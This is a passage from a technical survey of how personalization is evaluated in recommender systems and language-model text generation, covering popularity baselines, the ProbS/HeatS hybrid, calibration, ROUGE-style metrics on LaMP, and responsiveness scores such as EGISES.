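Researchers still widely use the popularity baseline. The survey *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls it simple but strong and notes that studies often include it as a lower bound. Some recommenders built on language models score below it.

In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 Xbox users playing interactive stories. At each turn, players usually chose what should happen next from four options. The researchers then tried to predict the last 20% of each player's choices.

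| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 without the player's history | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 with the player's history | 34.2% |
| Popularity baseline | 36.4% |
| Matrix factorization | 37.7% |

User context improved GPT-5's prediction accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, but the model still did worse than always predicting the most popular option. That baseline has an advantage unrelated to personalization because it uses other players' choices, while GPT-5 saw only the story, the options and the player's own history. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

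Matrix factorization, which predicts choices from a short list of numbers fitted to each user and each option, was the only method to beat the popularity baseline. Its lead was small, with overlapping confidence intervals, and came entirely from players who had tried only one game. For them, it was right 38.4% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the baseline. Among players who had tried two or more games, the baseline was slightly ahead, 37.8% to 36.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that these players may have been exploring and departing from their own past choices.

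*Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii, 2026) reports a much larger gap. For people with almost no history, a list of ten popular films contained at least one relevant film 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a system that used a neural network to reorder candidates. But this is weak evidence about large language models, because the network had only 22 million parameters. The study also reports that 200 films chosen at random from 49,157 included 61% of the relevant ones, when the expected share is about 0.4%, so at least some of its measurements are unreliable.

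Other studies compare language models with stronger baselines. In *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026), language models reordered candidates from a conventional recommender that used other people's ratings. None significantly improved on the original order on any of five datasets. One reason is that the candidates often didn't include the held-out items. On MovieLens, recall for the 100 candidates was only 17.4%, and reordering couldn't recover the missing items. The models also changed the order very little, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.957 between the original and new orders. The conventional recommender was already personalized, so the final lists could still be personalized even though the models didn't improve on it.

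Language models can do better when researchers train them for recommendation. *ORBIT* (2025) compared 12 recommenders on five public datasets and found that one using language models to represent users and items performed best overall. It did poorly on a dataset of beauty products that was too small to train it well.

Language models' good results on public datasets may partly reflect memorization. *Barlow Twins for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) excludes these models from its comparisons partly because earlier studies found that they often memorize such datasets. A model that has seen the held-out clicks in training can score well on them without being able to predict what users will choose next.

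### Can accuracy and difference rise together?

Recommending popular items is accurate but not very useful, because people find those items anyway and may even struggle to avoid them, as Lü and colleagues point out. Recommending obscure items makes lists more varied but is riskier. Many researchers therefore described a trade-off between accuracy and diversity, which includes how much lists differ between users. Zhou and colleagues showed that an algorithm can improve both.

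Their two main algorithms, ProbS and HeatS, use only records of who has collected what. Suppose Anna has collected one film. Ben has that film, plus a blockbuster and an obscure film. Chloe has Anna's film and the blockbuster, and two other people have only the blockbuster.

ProbS gives Anna's film one unit of score and splits it equally among the three people who have it. Each person's third is then split equally among their films. The blockbuster gets 1/9 from Ben and 1/6 from Chloe, for a total of 0.28, while the obscure film gets 1/9 from Ben, or 0.11. ProbS therefore recommends the blockbuster to Anna.

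HeatS takes averages instead. Anna's film starts with a score of 1 and the others with 0. Each person gets the average score of their films, which is 1/3 for Ben, 1/2 for Chloe and 0 for the other two. Each film then gets the average score of the people who have it. The blockbuster scores (1/3 + 1/2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.21 and the obscure film, which only Ben has, scores 0.33, so HeatS recommends the obscure film.

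The two calculations differ only in what they divide by. For a film a that the user might get and a film b that the user already has, let S be the sum of 1/(number of films the person has) over everyone who has both. ProbS divides S by the number of people who have b, and HeatS divides it by the number who have a, which penalizes popular recommendations. Writing these numbers as k(b) and k(a), the hybrid uses

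score = S / (k(a)^(1 − λ) × k(b)^λ),

added up over all the films the user has. Setting λ to 1 gives ProbS and setting it to 0 gives HeatS. In Anna's case, the blockbuster comes first if λ is above about 0.34.

Zhou and colleagues chose the λ that gave the held-out items the best average position in the full ranking. Compared with ProbS alone, the results for lists of 20 items were:

| Dataset | λ | Change in precision | Change in inter-user distance |
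|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix films | 0.23 | +16.5% | +28.5% |
| Music | 0.41 | +10.8% | +20.1% |
| Web bookmarks | 0.66 | −6.0% | +22.5% |

Precision fell on the bookmark data, but other values of λ improved both measures there too. The researchers tuned λ on the same held-out items used for scoring, which favors the hybrid somewhat, although tuning a single number carries little risk of overfitting. On the Netflix data, the hybrid raises the gain in precision over the popularity baseline from 20% to about 40%.

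Both measures could rise because ProbS gave too much weight to popularity. It recommended some blockbusters because many people had them, even if they had little to do with the user's own collection. A moderate penalty probably replaced some of these with less popular films that were more closely linked to what the user already liked. The new films were better guesses and differed more from user to user. A strong penalty fills the lists with films that hardly anyone wants, as HeatS does.

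The trade-off returns once an algorithm is well tuned, because making recommendations more different then reduces accuracy. *An improved HeatS+ProbS hybrid recommendation algorithm based on heterogeneous initial resource configurations* (2010) later changed the scores that items start with, which improved one measure of accuracy by a further 6%. *A probabilistic model to resolve diversity-accuracy challenge of recommendation systems* (Javari and Jalili, 2015) still describes a trade-off between precision and novelty, and its model lets a service adjust the balance with one parameter.

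### Calibration

Even an accurate list can leave out some of a user's interests. The Netflix paper *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. Given only these proportions, a recommender predicts the next film most accurately by choosing romance every time, so its list contains no action films. This is right 70% of the time, while choosing romance 70% of the time and action 30% is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

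A calibrated list has the same mix of genres as the user's history. Steck measures the discrepancy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

divergence = sum over genres of p × ln(p/q),

where p is the genre's share of the history and q is its share of the list. To avoid dividing by zero when a genre is missing, he replaces q with 0.99q + 0.01p. For the user in the example, lists of ten films give these values:

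| Romance films | Action films | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.13 |

Losing one action film raises the divergence slightly more than losing one romance, and losing all three action films raises it about 40 times as much as losing one. The divergence can exceed 1 and changes if the history and the list are swapped, so it is not a distance in the sense used here. According to the survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), most later studies use the same measure.

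Calibration alone is a weak test of fit. For a user whose history is 70% romance and 30% action, seven random romances and three random action films would score a perfect 0, and so would the same list given to everyone with that mix. Calibrated lists can also keep people within their past interests, so Steck suggests adding a small share of every genre to the target.

Steck calibrates a recommender by building each list one film at a time, balancing the films' predicted appeal against the divergence. On MovieLens data, a small weight on calibration reduced the average divergence of ten-film lists from 0.677 to 0.465, with recall unchanged at 0.209. Equal weights on appeal and calibration reduced the divergence to 0.274 and recall to 0.199. With almost all the weight on calibration, the divergence fell to 0.054 and recall to 0.090.

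How much accuracy a calibrated list loses depends on how accuracy is measured. Precision and recall count every hit, but someone choosing a film for the evening needs only one. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) models a viewer who wants either a romance or an action film and will watch the best film of that kind on the list. The films' values are random draws from an exponential distribution, so adding an nth film of one kind raises the expected value of the best one by 1/n of the average film's value. With Steck's proportions, the viewer wants a romance with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3, so the nth romance adds 0.7/n of that average and the nth action film adds 0.3/n. The ten most valuable additions are seven romances and three action films, so the best ten-film list for this viewer is exactly calibrated.

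Calibration can also improve accuracy by the usual measures. In *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) adjusted the mix of content types on Spotify's home page to suit the user's situation. Precision and engagement improved in offline and online tests, especially for podcasts and other types that the page had under-represented.

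## Comparing generated text with the user's own writing

Recommender evaluations hide some of a user's clicks and check whether the recommender can predict them. Benchmarks for personalized text similarly hide something the user wrote, have a language model write it from a description or a related text, and measure how similar the result is to the original. The original serves as the reference, so nobody has to write one for the test.

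*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) has seven tasks built this way, mostly from public data. In three, the model predicts which of two papers a researcher will cite, which tag a person will give a film, or how many stars a reviewer will award. In the other four, it writes a news headline, the title of a research paper, the subject line of an email, or a tweet. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds four tasks with longer texts: emails, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts.

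### From an old paper to a score

For the title task, Salemi and colleagues chose authors with at least 50 papers and made two versions of the test. The version split by time tests the model on each author's newest paper and uses older papers as user context. The version split by user tests the model on authors who were not in the training data. Its test papers are chosen at random, so the user context can include papers written after the test paper.

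The model is asked to write a title for a test paper from its abstract, and the paper's actual title is the reference. A search program picks a few of the author's other papers, usually those most similar to the test abstract. The prompt lists their titles and abstracts, followed by the test abstract.

One paper in LongLaMP is titled "Reactive and dynamic local search for max-clique: Engineering effective building blocks". Suppose a model is given the abstract and generates the title "Algorithmic building blocks for the maximum clique problem". If "max-clique" counts as two words, the original title has 12 words and the generated title has eight. They share four: "building", "blocks", "for" and "clique".

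ROUGE-1, the most common score on these benchmarks, counts shared words:

precision = 4/8 = 0.50,

recall = 4/12 = 0.33,

F-measure = 2 × 4 / (8 + 12) = 0.40.

ROUGE-L replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. Here the longest sequence is two words, such as "building blocks", so the F-measure is 2 × 2 / 20 = 0.20.

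Papers do not always report the same version of ROUGE-1. *PLUME* (2026) defines it as recall, which would give this title 0.33. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) uses the F-measure and first reduces words to their stems, so that "search" and "searches" match.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on precision and penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. On single words alone, the proposed title scores 0.50 × e^(1 − 12/8) = 0.30. METEOR also matches stems and synonyms, gives recall more weight than precision, and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered.

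The word-overlap calculations above treat "maximum" and "max" as completely different words. BERTScore can give partial credit for the match because it compares words by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a word in its context. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. If "maximum" and "max" have a similarity of 0.9 and "clique" matches itself perfectly, then "maximum clique" scores 0.95 against "max clique", compared with 0.50 on ROUGE-1.

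The drawback is that almost any two fluent sentences on related subjects look similar. *PersoBench* (Afzoon, Jamali and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on personalized conversation. On the two datasets with short replies, every model had an average BERTScore between 0.75 and 0.86.

The user affects all of these scores only through the reference. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that the usual metrics leave the user out of the evaluation and may not suit personalized text.

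### Alice and Bob's summaries

Accuracy in the three-system example is 1 minus the distance from a summary to its reader's reference. System Same, which ignores the user, scores highest at 0.65, followed by System Fitted at 0.60 and System Off-target at 0.20.

System Same scores well because its text has something in common with both references. The references are 0.6 apart, so by the triangle inequality a single text can have an average accuracy of at most 0.70. System Fitted would need an average accuracy above 0.70 to guarantee that it outscores every generic summary.

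A generic text can score even better with ROUGE, because one minus the ROUGE-1 F-measure is the distance that violated the triangle inequality in the "storm" and "flood" example.

Subtracting a generic score doesn't rescue System Fitted. If System Same's text is the generic output, System Fitted has a gain of −0.05.

### What else raises the score

Most of the score usually comes from the topic, which the model can get from the request. Salemi and colleagues trained FlanT5-base, a small language model, on each task. When it generated paper titles, using data split by time, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.462 without user context and 0.479 with the best selection of the user's past papers, so the generic output scored 96% as high as the personalized output.

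Some inputs even contain parts of the reference. LongLaMP's abstract task gives the model the paper's title and five keywords that a language model extracted from the reference abstract. For the max-clique paper, four of the five appear word for word in that abstract. The review task supplies the user's star rating and the user's own summary of the review. In LaMP's tweet task, the input is a ChatGPT paraphrase of the tweet that the model has to reproduce.

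Overlap scores also depend on **length**. If a reference has 300 words and a model writes 100, its ROUGE-1 F-measure cannot exceed 2 × 100 / 400 = 0.50, even if every word matches. A user's past documents can therefore raise the score just by showing the model how much to write. In LongLaMP's Reddit task, user context raised GPT-3.5's METEOR score from 0.153 to 0.208 but slightly lowered its ROUGE-L, from 0.140 to 0.137. Longer posts may explain this difference, because METEOR favors recall.

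Retrieved documents also supply facts, such as the name of a project or a colleague. On email subject lines in the version split by user, FlanT5-base scored 0.379 without user context. Adding one random email from the sender's history raised the score to 0.486, only slightly above the 0.473 from adding a random email from anyone's history. Adding the sender's email with the most similar wording raised it to 0.586. A random email from the sender also shows the sender's style, so the extra 0.10 from choosing a similar one probably comes mostly from content.

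Some of that content may come from later emails in the same conversation, which often have the same subject line. The sender's history can include these emails when the data is split by user. When Salemi and colleagues split the emails by time instead, the best selection of past emails raised the score by only 0.07, compared with 0.21 in the version split by user. The two versions also differ in other ways, so later emails may not fully explain the gap.

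Finding the right project name is useful to the sender, but it tests search more than the model's ability to write like a particular person. Gains from it can also dominate an average across tasks. Kumar and colleagues found that, with Llama 2 on new users, user context raised ROUGE-1 by 97% for emails and by 4% to 16% for the other three tasks.

### Recent results

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer and larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, on LaMP. Their method, ENOUGH, adds past documents to the prompt one at a time and stops when another is unlikely to help. The table compares ENOUGH's ROUGE-1 scores with those of a simple word-matching search and with the 2023 results for FlanT5-base, all on the version of LaMP split by time.

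| Task | FlanT5-base, no user context | FlanT5-base, best user context | Qwen3.5-9B, word-matching search | Qwen3.5-9B, ENOUGH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.190 | 0.199 |
| Paper titles | 0.462 | 0.479 | 0.455 | 0.482 |
| Tweets | 0.462 | 0.516 | 0.493 | 0.530 |

When generating paper titles, Qwen3.5-9B with documents from a simple search scored lower than FlanT5-base with no user context, despite having about 36 times as many parameters. FlanT5-base had trained on thousands of titles from the same collection, and Qwen3.5-9B had not. This training apparently helped more than using a better model and giving it information about the author.

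Small differences between these columns mean little, because the studies may have scored different documents or used different scoring methods. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026), for example, reports results on LaMP's validation data because the organizers withhold the test data.

Liu and colleagues measured how much a user's documents improved on a generic prompt by comparing the probability that Qwen3.5-9B assigned to the reference text. Adding the documents raised the log probability by an average of 0.041 per token, which makes each token about 4% more likely on average. When every prompt included exactly five documents, results were worse than with none in 23.2% of cases. With ten documents, this rose to 31.7%.

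The usual generic baseline is the same model without user context, as in *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) and *PrefReward* (2026). A model trained on many users' documents is a stricter baseline because it has already learned the usual length and format. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) uses such a baseline on LongLaMP and reports the percentage of users whose ROUGE score improves, as well as the average. The researchers averaged ten outputs per request on two of the tasks because scores for the same request varied considerably between samples.

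### When users read instead of write

All these tests need something that the user wrote. That makes sense for a tool that drafts a person's emails, but people mostly read a chatbot's answers. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) points out that there is generally no user-written text to compare those answers with. Past writing is a poor substitute, since someone who writes long, rambling messages may want short answers. Even LaMP's headline-generation task personalizes for the journalist who writes the headline, not for the people who read it.

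Researchers can replace the reference with a list of what a good answer should cover, as in LaMP-QA, a dataset of personal questions. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) instead takes reference answers to LaMP-QA's questions from another dataset and scores outputs with ROUGE-L. A study like this can have few questions left to score after most are set aside for training or other uses. This one had about 100 in each of three subject areas.

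### Counting words from the profile

Another option is to compare a reply with the user context itself. Ma, Dou and colleagues (2021), in *One Chatbot Per Person*, did this for chatbots that answer posts on behalf of a particular user of Weibo or Reddit. They used two measures alongside BLEU and ROUGE-L. P-F1 is the F-measure for words shared between the new reply and the user's past replies. P-Cover gives rare words more weight:

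P-Cover = (total weight of the words shared with one past reply) / (number of words in the new reply),

using whichever past reply gives the highest value.

Suppose a user's only past reply is "My dog loves the beach", and the weights are 4 for "beach", 3 for "dog", 2 for "loves" and 0.5 each for "my" and "the". Someone now asks what the user did on Sunday.

| Reply | P-F1 | P-Cover |
|---|---|---|
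| I took my dog to the beach | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| My dog loves the beach | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| My dog hates the beach | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Beach | 0.33 | 4.00 |

Only the first reply properly answers the question, but replies that repeat or contradict the profile score higher on both measures. The single word "Beach" has the highest P-Cover because dividing by reply length favors short replies made of rare words.

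Ma and colleagues' chatbot can copy words from the user's past replies, which gives it an advantage on these measures. On Weibo, it had a P-F1 of 7.0%, compared with 1.7% for a basic chatbot without user context. Both scores are low because real histories are long, and one reply can include only a small part of their vocabulary. But Ma and colleagues' chatbot also came closer to the user's actual reply, with a ROUGE-L of 14.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 8.7 for the basic chatbot.

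Three annotators also judged whether replies from nine chatbots reflected personal information. The chatbot ranking based on their judgments has a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by P-F1 and 0.50 with the ranking by P-Cover. The higher correlation is weaker evidence for P-F1 than it seems, because the annotators were looking for information shared with the user's history, which is close to what P-F1 counts.

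Afzoon and colleagues use a consistency score based on meaning instead of shared words. A language model classifies each sentence of the profile as supporting the reply, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score rises with support and falls with contradiction. On one of the datasets with short replies, the eight models' consistency scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 with ordinary prompts, a much wider spread than their BERTScores. This method should penalize the reply about hating the beach, but a chatbot can still score well by restating the profile regardless of the question.

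## Responsiveness: whether outputs differ as much as users do

Inter-user distance and accuracy rank the three summarizers in opposite orders, and neither measure accounts for how different Alice's and Bob's own summaries are. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Vansh, Rank and colleagues, 2023) proposed EGISES, a score that does. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as the first metric designed to assess how a summarizer responds to users' preferences.

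For each pair of readers of the same article, EGISES compares the distance between their references with the distance between their outputs. Leaving out some weights, the calculation is

ratio = (smaller of the two distances) / (larger of the two distances),

responsiveness = average ratio over all pairs of readers,

EGISES = 1 − responsiveness.

EGISES measures insensitivity, so a low score is good. Dasgupta and colleagues later named the average ratio DEGRESS, for "degree of responsiveness", and restated EGISES as 1 − DEGRESS. The example has only one pair of readers, so each system's responsiveness is a single ratio.

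| System | Distance between references | Distance between outputs | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-target | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Fitted | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Same | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

System Same now comes last, as it should, but System Off-target gets a perfect score for two summaries that neither reader wanted. The formula doesn't compare each summary with its own reader's reference, so the score, like inter-user distance, would stay the same if System Fitted swapped its two summaries. The next section covers scores that add a penalty for inaccurate outputs.

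Responsiveness improves on inter-user distance in one respect, because it penalizes outputs that differ more than the users do. If two readers wrote nearly identical headlines, 0.1 apart, and a system gave them headlines 0.5 apart, the ratio would be only 0.2.

### The full formula

The published version adjusts both distances before dividing. For readers j and k of an article, it computes

w(j, k) = (distance between references j and k) / (distance between reference j and the article),

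R(j, k) = (distance between references j and k) × exp(w(j, k)) / (sum of exp(w(j, l)) over all readers l).

O(j, k) is the same expression with the outputs in place of the references. Then, for n readers,

DEGRESS for reader j = (1/n) × sum over k of (min(R, O) + ε) / (max(R, O) + ε),

where ε is a tiny number, added by Dasgupta and colleagues, that prevents division by zero. A system's score is the average over readers and then over articles.

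The fraction in R gives more weight to readers whose references are further from reader j's. Suppose reader j is Alice, and her reference is 0.6 from the article, 0.6 from Bob's reference and 0.3 from Carol's. Then w is 1 for Bob and 0.5 for Carol, which gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38.

These weights can lower a system's score even when its summaries differ between users exactly as much as the references do. Suppose this is true of the summaries for Alice, Bob and Carol, but Alice's summary is only 0.3 from the article. The weights for the outputs are then 0.73 and 0.27, the ratios are 0.85 and 0.71, and Alice's score is 0.78 instead of 1. The score drops because Alice's summary is closer to the article than her reference is, which has little to do with personalization.

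As written, the sum also compares each reader with themselves. Both distances are then 0, so the ratio is ε/ε = 1. With four readers per article, even System Same would score 0.25, and EGISES could never exceed 0.75. Dasgupta and colleagues report EGISES scores from 0.10 to 0.99, so they must have skipped these comparisons. In the two-reader example, skipping them makes each weight 1, and the full formula gives the same scores as the simple ratio.

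### The size of differences and their pattern

A system can get a high ratio by making its outputs differ by about the right amount, even if it ignores which readers differ most. Suppose the pairwise distances between three readers' references are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The table gives the simple ratios for two systems.

| System | Distances between outputs | Ratios | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
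| Gives every pair texts 0.5 apart | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60, 1.00, 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Halves every difference | 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second system's outputs differ in exact proportion to the differences between readers, but on a smaller scale, and it scores lower than a system that treats all pairs of readers alike. The second system would score higher than the other if the measure were the correlation between the distances between readers and the distances between outputs.

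This matters for language models, because sampling alone makes their outputs differ. A model whose outputs didn't depend on the reader could produce texts about 0.5 apart by chance and score 0.77 here. An evaluator could estimate the noise floor, the score that comes from sampling alone, by generating the same number of outputs without user context, assigning them to readers at random, and computing their responsiveness.

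Pairs of readers who agree cause a different problem. If two people write exactly the same headline and the system gives them different ones, the ratio is almost 0, even if the wording barely differs.

### How far accuracy and responsiveness can separate

Vansh and colleagues argue that accuracy cannot measure personalization, and they sketch a proof. For example, texts can be represented as points on a map, with Alice's and Bob's references 0.6 apart and each summary 0.2 from its reader's reference. Each summary can move in a circle around its reference and keep an accuracy of 0.80, even as the distance between the two summaries changes.

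| Position of the summaries | Distance between them | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Between the references, facing each other | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Both shifted in the same direction | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| On the far sides of the references | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Dasgupta and colleagues prove the converse by rotating both summaries together around the article. The summaries' distances from each other and from the article stay the same, so responsiveness doesn't change, but the summaries move closer to the references or further away. For example, System Off-target's two summaries are the right distance apart but away from the references.

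The proofs show that neither score determines the other in general. They do not show that the scores are unrelated, and the triangle inequality limits how far they can separate. One route from Alice's summary to Bob's passes through Alice's reference and then Bob's, so the distance between the summaries is at most the distance between the references plus the two readers' errors. (A reader's error is the distance from the summary to the reference.) The same argument works in the other direction, from one reference to the other through the summaries. Together they give

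|distance between outputs − distance between references| ≤ Alice's error + Bob's error,

and therefore

responsiveness ≥ 1 − (Alice's error + Bob's error) / (distance between references).

If both errors are 0, responsiveness must be 1. With errors of 0.05 each, responsiveness is at least 0.83. With errors of 0.2 each, it is at least 0.33, which is the lowest value in the table above. Once the errors add up to 0.6, the distance between the references, the lower bound is 0.

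System Fitted's errors add up to 0.8, so its responsiveness of 0.83 doesn't follow from its accuracy. The same is probably true of real systems, since the best title generators in the previous section had ROUGE-1 scores of about 0.48, which corresponds very roughly to an error of 0.5 per reader. Measuring responsiveness therefore adds information about today's systems, though it would add less if their outputs were close to what each reader wanted.

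### Measuring distance with word frequencies

The proof assumes a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, but the one Vansh and colleagues used in their experiments does not. They represent each summary as a probability distribution over words, in which a word's probability is proportional to its frequency in the summary divided by its frequency in the article. If a summary uses two words equally often, one that appears once in the article has ten times the probability of one that appears ten times. When a summary contains a word that the article lacks, such as "desk" for an article about a table, a language model estimates how closely that word is related to the article's words.

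The distance between two texts is then the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For word probabilities P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used to measure calibration. Unlike KL, it doesn't change when P and Q trade places, and with logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1.

The texts "storm", "flood" and "storm flood" again show the problem. If the article uses both words equally often, the divergence between "storm" and "flood" is 1, but "storm flood" has a divergence of only 0.31 from each. Suppose a system gives "storm flood" to two readers whose references are "storm" and "flood". Their errors add up to 0.62. The divergence is 0 between the outputs and 1 between the references, and this difference of 1 is larger than 0.62, so the bound fails.

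Taking the square root of the divergence solves this, because the square root satisfies the triangle inequality. The errors in the example become 0.56 each and add up to 1.12. Even without the square root, perfect accuracy guarantees perfect responsiveness, since a divergence of 0 means two texts have identical word probabilities.

The choice of distance affects both the scores and the ranking of models. Dasgupta and colleagues computed EGISES for the same ten summarizers with seven distances. BigBird-Pegasus, a model for summarizing long documents, ranked first with six distances and fifth with InfoLM, which compares the words a language model predicts in each text. BigBird-Pegasus's EGISES was 0.10 with a version of ROUGE and 0.39 with BERTScore, so scores computed with different distances are not comparable.

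### Ten summarizers on news headlines

Vansh and colleagues tested these ten summarizers on PENS, the Microsoft dataset behind the example of Alice and Bob. It contains 113,762 news articles in 15 categories. The training data records which articles visitors to a news site clicked or skipped in the summer of 2019. The test data consists of headlines that 103 readers wrote for themselves. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2024) report in *Are Large Language Models In-Context Personalized Summarizers?* that these readers were college students and that professional editors removed headlines that were inaccurate, too short or too long. The "summaries" in this test are therefore headlines, and the articles' original headlines average about ten words.

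Five of the summarizers were built for PENS and personalize headlines using a reader's click history. The other five are general summarizers that cannot take a click history as input. To make their outputs differ between readers, Vansh and colleagues put each reader's own headline at the top of the article as its title. The table compares EGISES with the models' ranks on two accuracy measures.

| Summarizer | User context | EGISES (lower is better) | Rank by ROUGE-L | Rank by METEOR |
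|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird-Pegasus | Reader's reference | 0.429 | 1 | 3 |
| SimCLS | Reader's reference | 0.557 | 7 | 1 |
| BRIO | Reader's reference | 0.661 | 8 | 2 |
| ProphetNet | Reader's reference | 0.866 | 9 | 4 |
| T5 | Reader's reference | 0.882 | 10 | 5 |
| PENS-NAML T1 | Click history | 0.899 | 4 | 10 |
| PENS-NRMS T1 | Click history | 0.916 | 2 | 9 |
| PENS-EBNR T1 | Click history | 0.953 | 6 | 7 |
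| PENS-EBNR T2 | Click history | 0.995 | 3 | 8 |
| PENS-NRMS T2 | Click history | 0.997 | 5 | 6 |

The table's ranking is hard to interpret because the top five models were given the target headline in their input. A program that copied it would have had perfect responsiveness and accuracy. The scores are a useful check on the metric because they show that EGISES can detect differences researchers put into the input, but they don't show that BigBird-Pegasus could predict the headline someone wants from their reading history.

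The other five models were designed for personalization, but all had a responsiveness of about 0.10 or less, meaning they gave different readers nearly the same headline. The ranking of the ten models stayed the same when Vansh and colleagues recomputed the scores on random samples containing as little as 20% of the data.

They also compared the ranking by EGISES with rankings by four accuracy measures. The table they published has a row of Spearman correlations from −0.56 to 0.24, but recalculating from the models' ranks shows that the Spearman and Kendall rows are swapped. The signs are also easy to misread, because a low EGISES is good. Counting agreement as positive, the Spearman correlations are:

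| Accuracy measure | Spearman correlation with responsiveness |
|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.73 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 0.68 |
| BLEU | −0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.18 |

Vansh and colleagues take the inconsistency as evidence that accuracy and personalization are unrelated. But two of the correlations are fairly strong, and with ten systems, either would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Summary length may explain most of the disagreement. The general summarizers are best known for results on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where summaries usually run to several sentences. A long summary that includes the reader's headline scores well on METEOR, which favors recall, but poorly on ROUGE-L, which also penalizes the extra words. This would explain why the five general models take the top five places on METEOR while four of them take the bottom four on ROUGE-L.

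Vansh and colleagues did not test EGISES directly against human judgment. They considered such a test impractical because people would have to judge how different the references are, how different the outputs are, and whether the two differences match. Instead, they argued from the correlation r₁ between human judgments and an accuracy measure, and the correlation r₂ between that measure and EGISES. If both are positive and r₁² + r₂² > 1, then human judgments and EGISES must also be positively correlated.

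The argument is weak for two reasons. The first correlation is about 0.7, so the second has to exceed 0.71. Vansh and colleagues say 0.3 is enough, but of the four values they report, only the 0.90 for ROUGE-L exceeds 0.71. The others are 0.56, 0.52 and 0.42. The two correlations also involve different quantities, because the first uses ROUGE-L to score summaries for accuracy, while the second uses it as the distance in the responsiveness formula.

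### Adding user context to a prompt

Language models can take a reader's history or past headlines directly in the prompt, so researchers no longer need to supply the answer as a title. Patel and colleagues used EGISES to test whether such models actually draw on this information. Their framework, iCOPERNICUS, assumes that a model that personalizes should become more responsive when the prompt contains more user context. It tests three additions:

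- two articles with the headlines the reader wrote for them
- the reader's history of clicked and skipped articles
- the same information about a second reader, for contrast

Patel and colleagues ran 17 models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, mostly variants of Llama 2 and Mistral from 2023. They counted 15 as failing because at least one addition made the model less responsive. Tulu V2 DPO 7B had the highest responsiveness and would have ranked first by EGISES alone, but it failed every test. It scored 0.675 with only the reading history, 0.655 with only the example headlines, and 0.644 with both.

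The two models counted as passing were Orca 2 7B and Zephyr 7B β. Zephyr should have failed too by the framework's definitions, because adding the reading history to the examples reduced its responsiveness from 0.641 to 0.631. Orca 2 improved in every comparison, but by as little as 0.003.

Differences this small could be noise, since the models sampled their outputs at random. The prompts also had a fixed total length, so adding one kind of information meant cutting another. The reading history shrank from 1,200 tokens to 850 when the prompt also included examples and a second reader. A model could become less responsive because its prompt contained less of the history, even if it used everything it received.

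All six prompt types included some user context, so the study does not show how much responsiveness comes from sampling alone. Another test suggests that sampling could account for a lot of it. When Patel and colleagues replaced one reader's information with random material in the two-reader prompts, the three models they tested got worse by only 0.28% to 2.2%. The small decline suggests that responsiveness depended little on whether the information belonged to the right person, although Patel and colleagues take it as support for iCOPERNICUS. A random profile can still make two outputs differ, and the formula doesn't measure whether they differ in the right way.

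### Use in 2025 and 2026

Dasgupta and colleagues describe responsiveness as necessary but not sufficient for personalization. Recent studies mostly use it as one part of PerSEval, the group's combined score. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (Chatterjee, Sonawane and colleagues, 2025) explains EGISES but evaluates its summarizers with PerSEval. *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (Chatterjee, Kanjaria and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a system that learns from several kinds of user history. Each team includes two of the researchers who developed EGISES. *Not All Is Lost* (2026), a paper on how systems store user preferences, also includes DEGRESS as part of PerSEval.

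One obstacle to wider use is a lack of suitable data. Measuring responsiveness requires references from at least two people for the same input, and most benchmarks, including LaMP, have only one per input. The 2025 study of summarizers identifies only two real datasets, PENS and PersonalSum, with both reading histories and several readers' summaries of the same article. PersonalSum is in Norwegian and was too small for the researchers' purposes.

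## Scores that combine responsiveness with accuracy

A score has to use both responsiveness and accuracy to rank System Fitted first, because System Same has the highest accuracy of the three summarizers despite having no responsiveness, and System Off-target has perfect responsiveness despite its poor accuracy. P-Accuracy (2023) and PerSEval (2024) are two such scores, both published by the group that developed EGISES.

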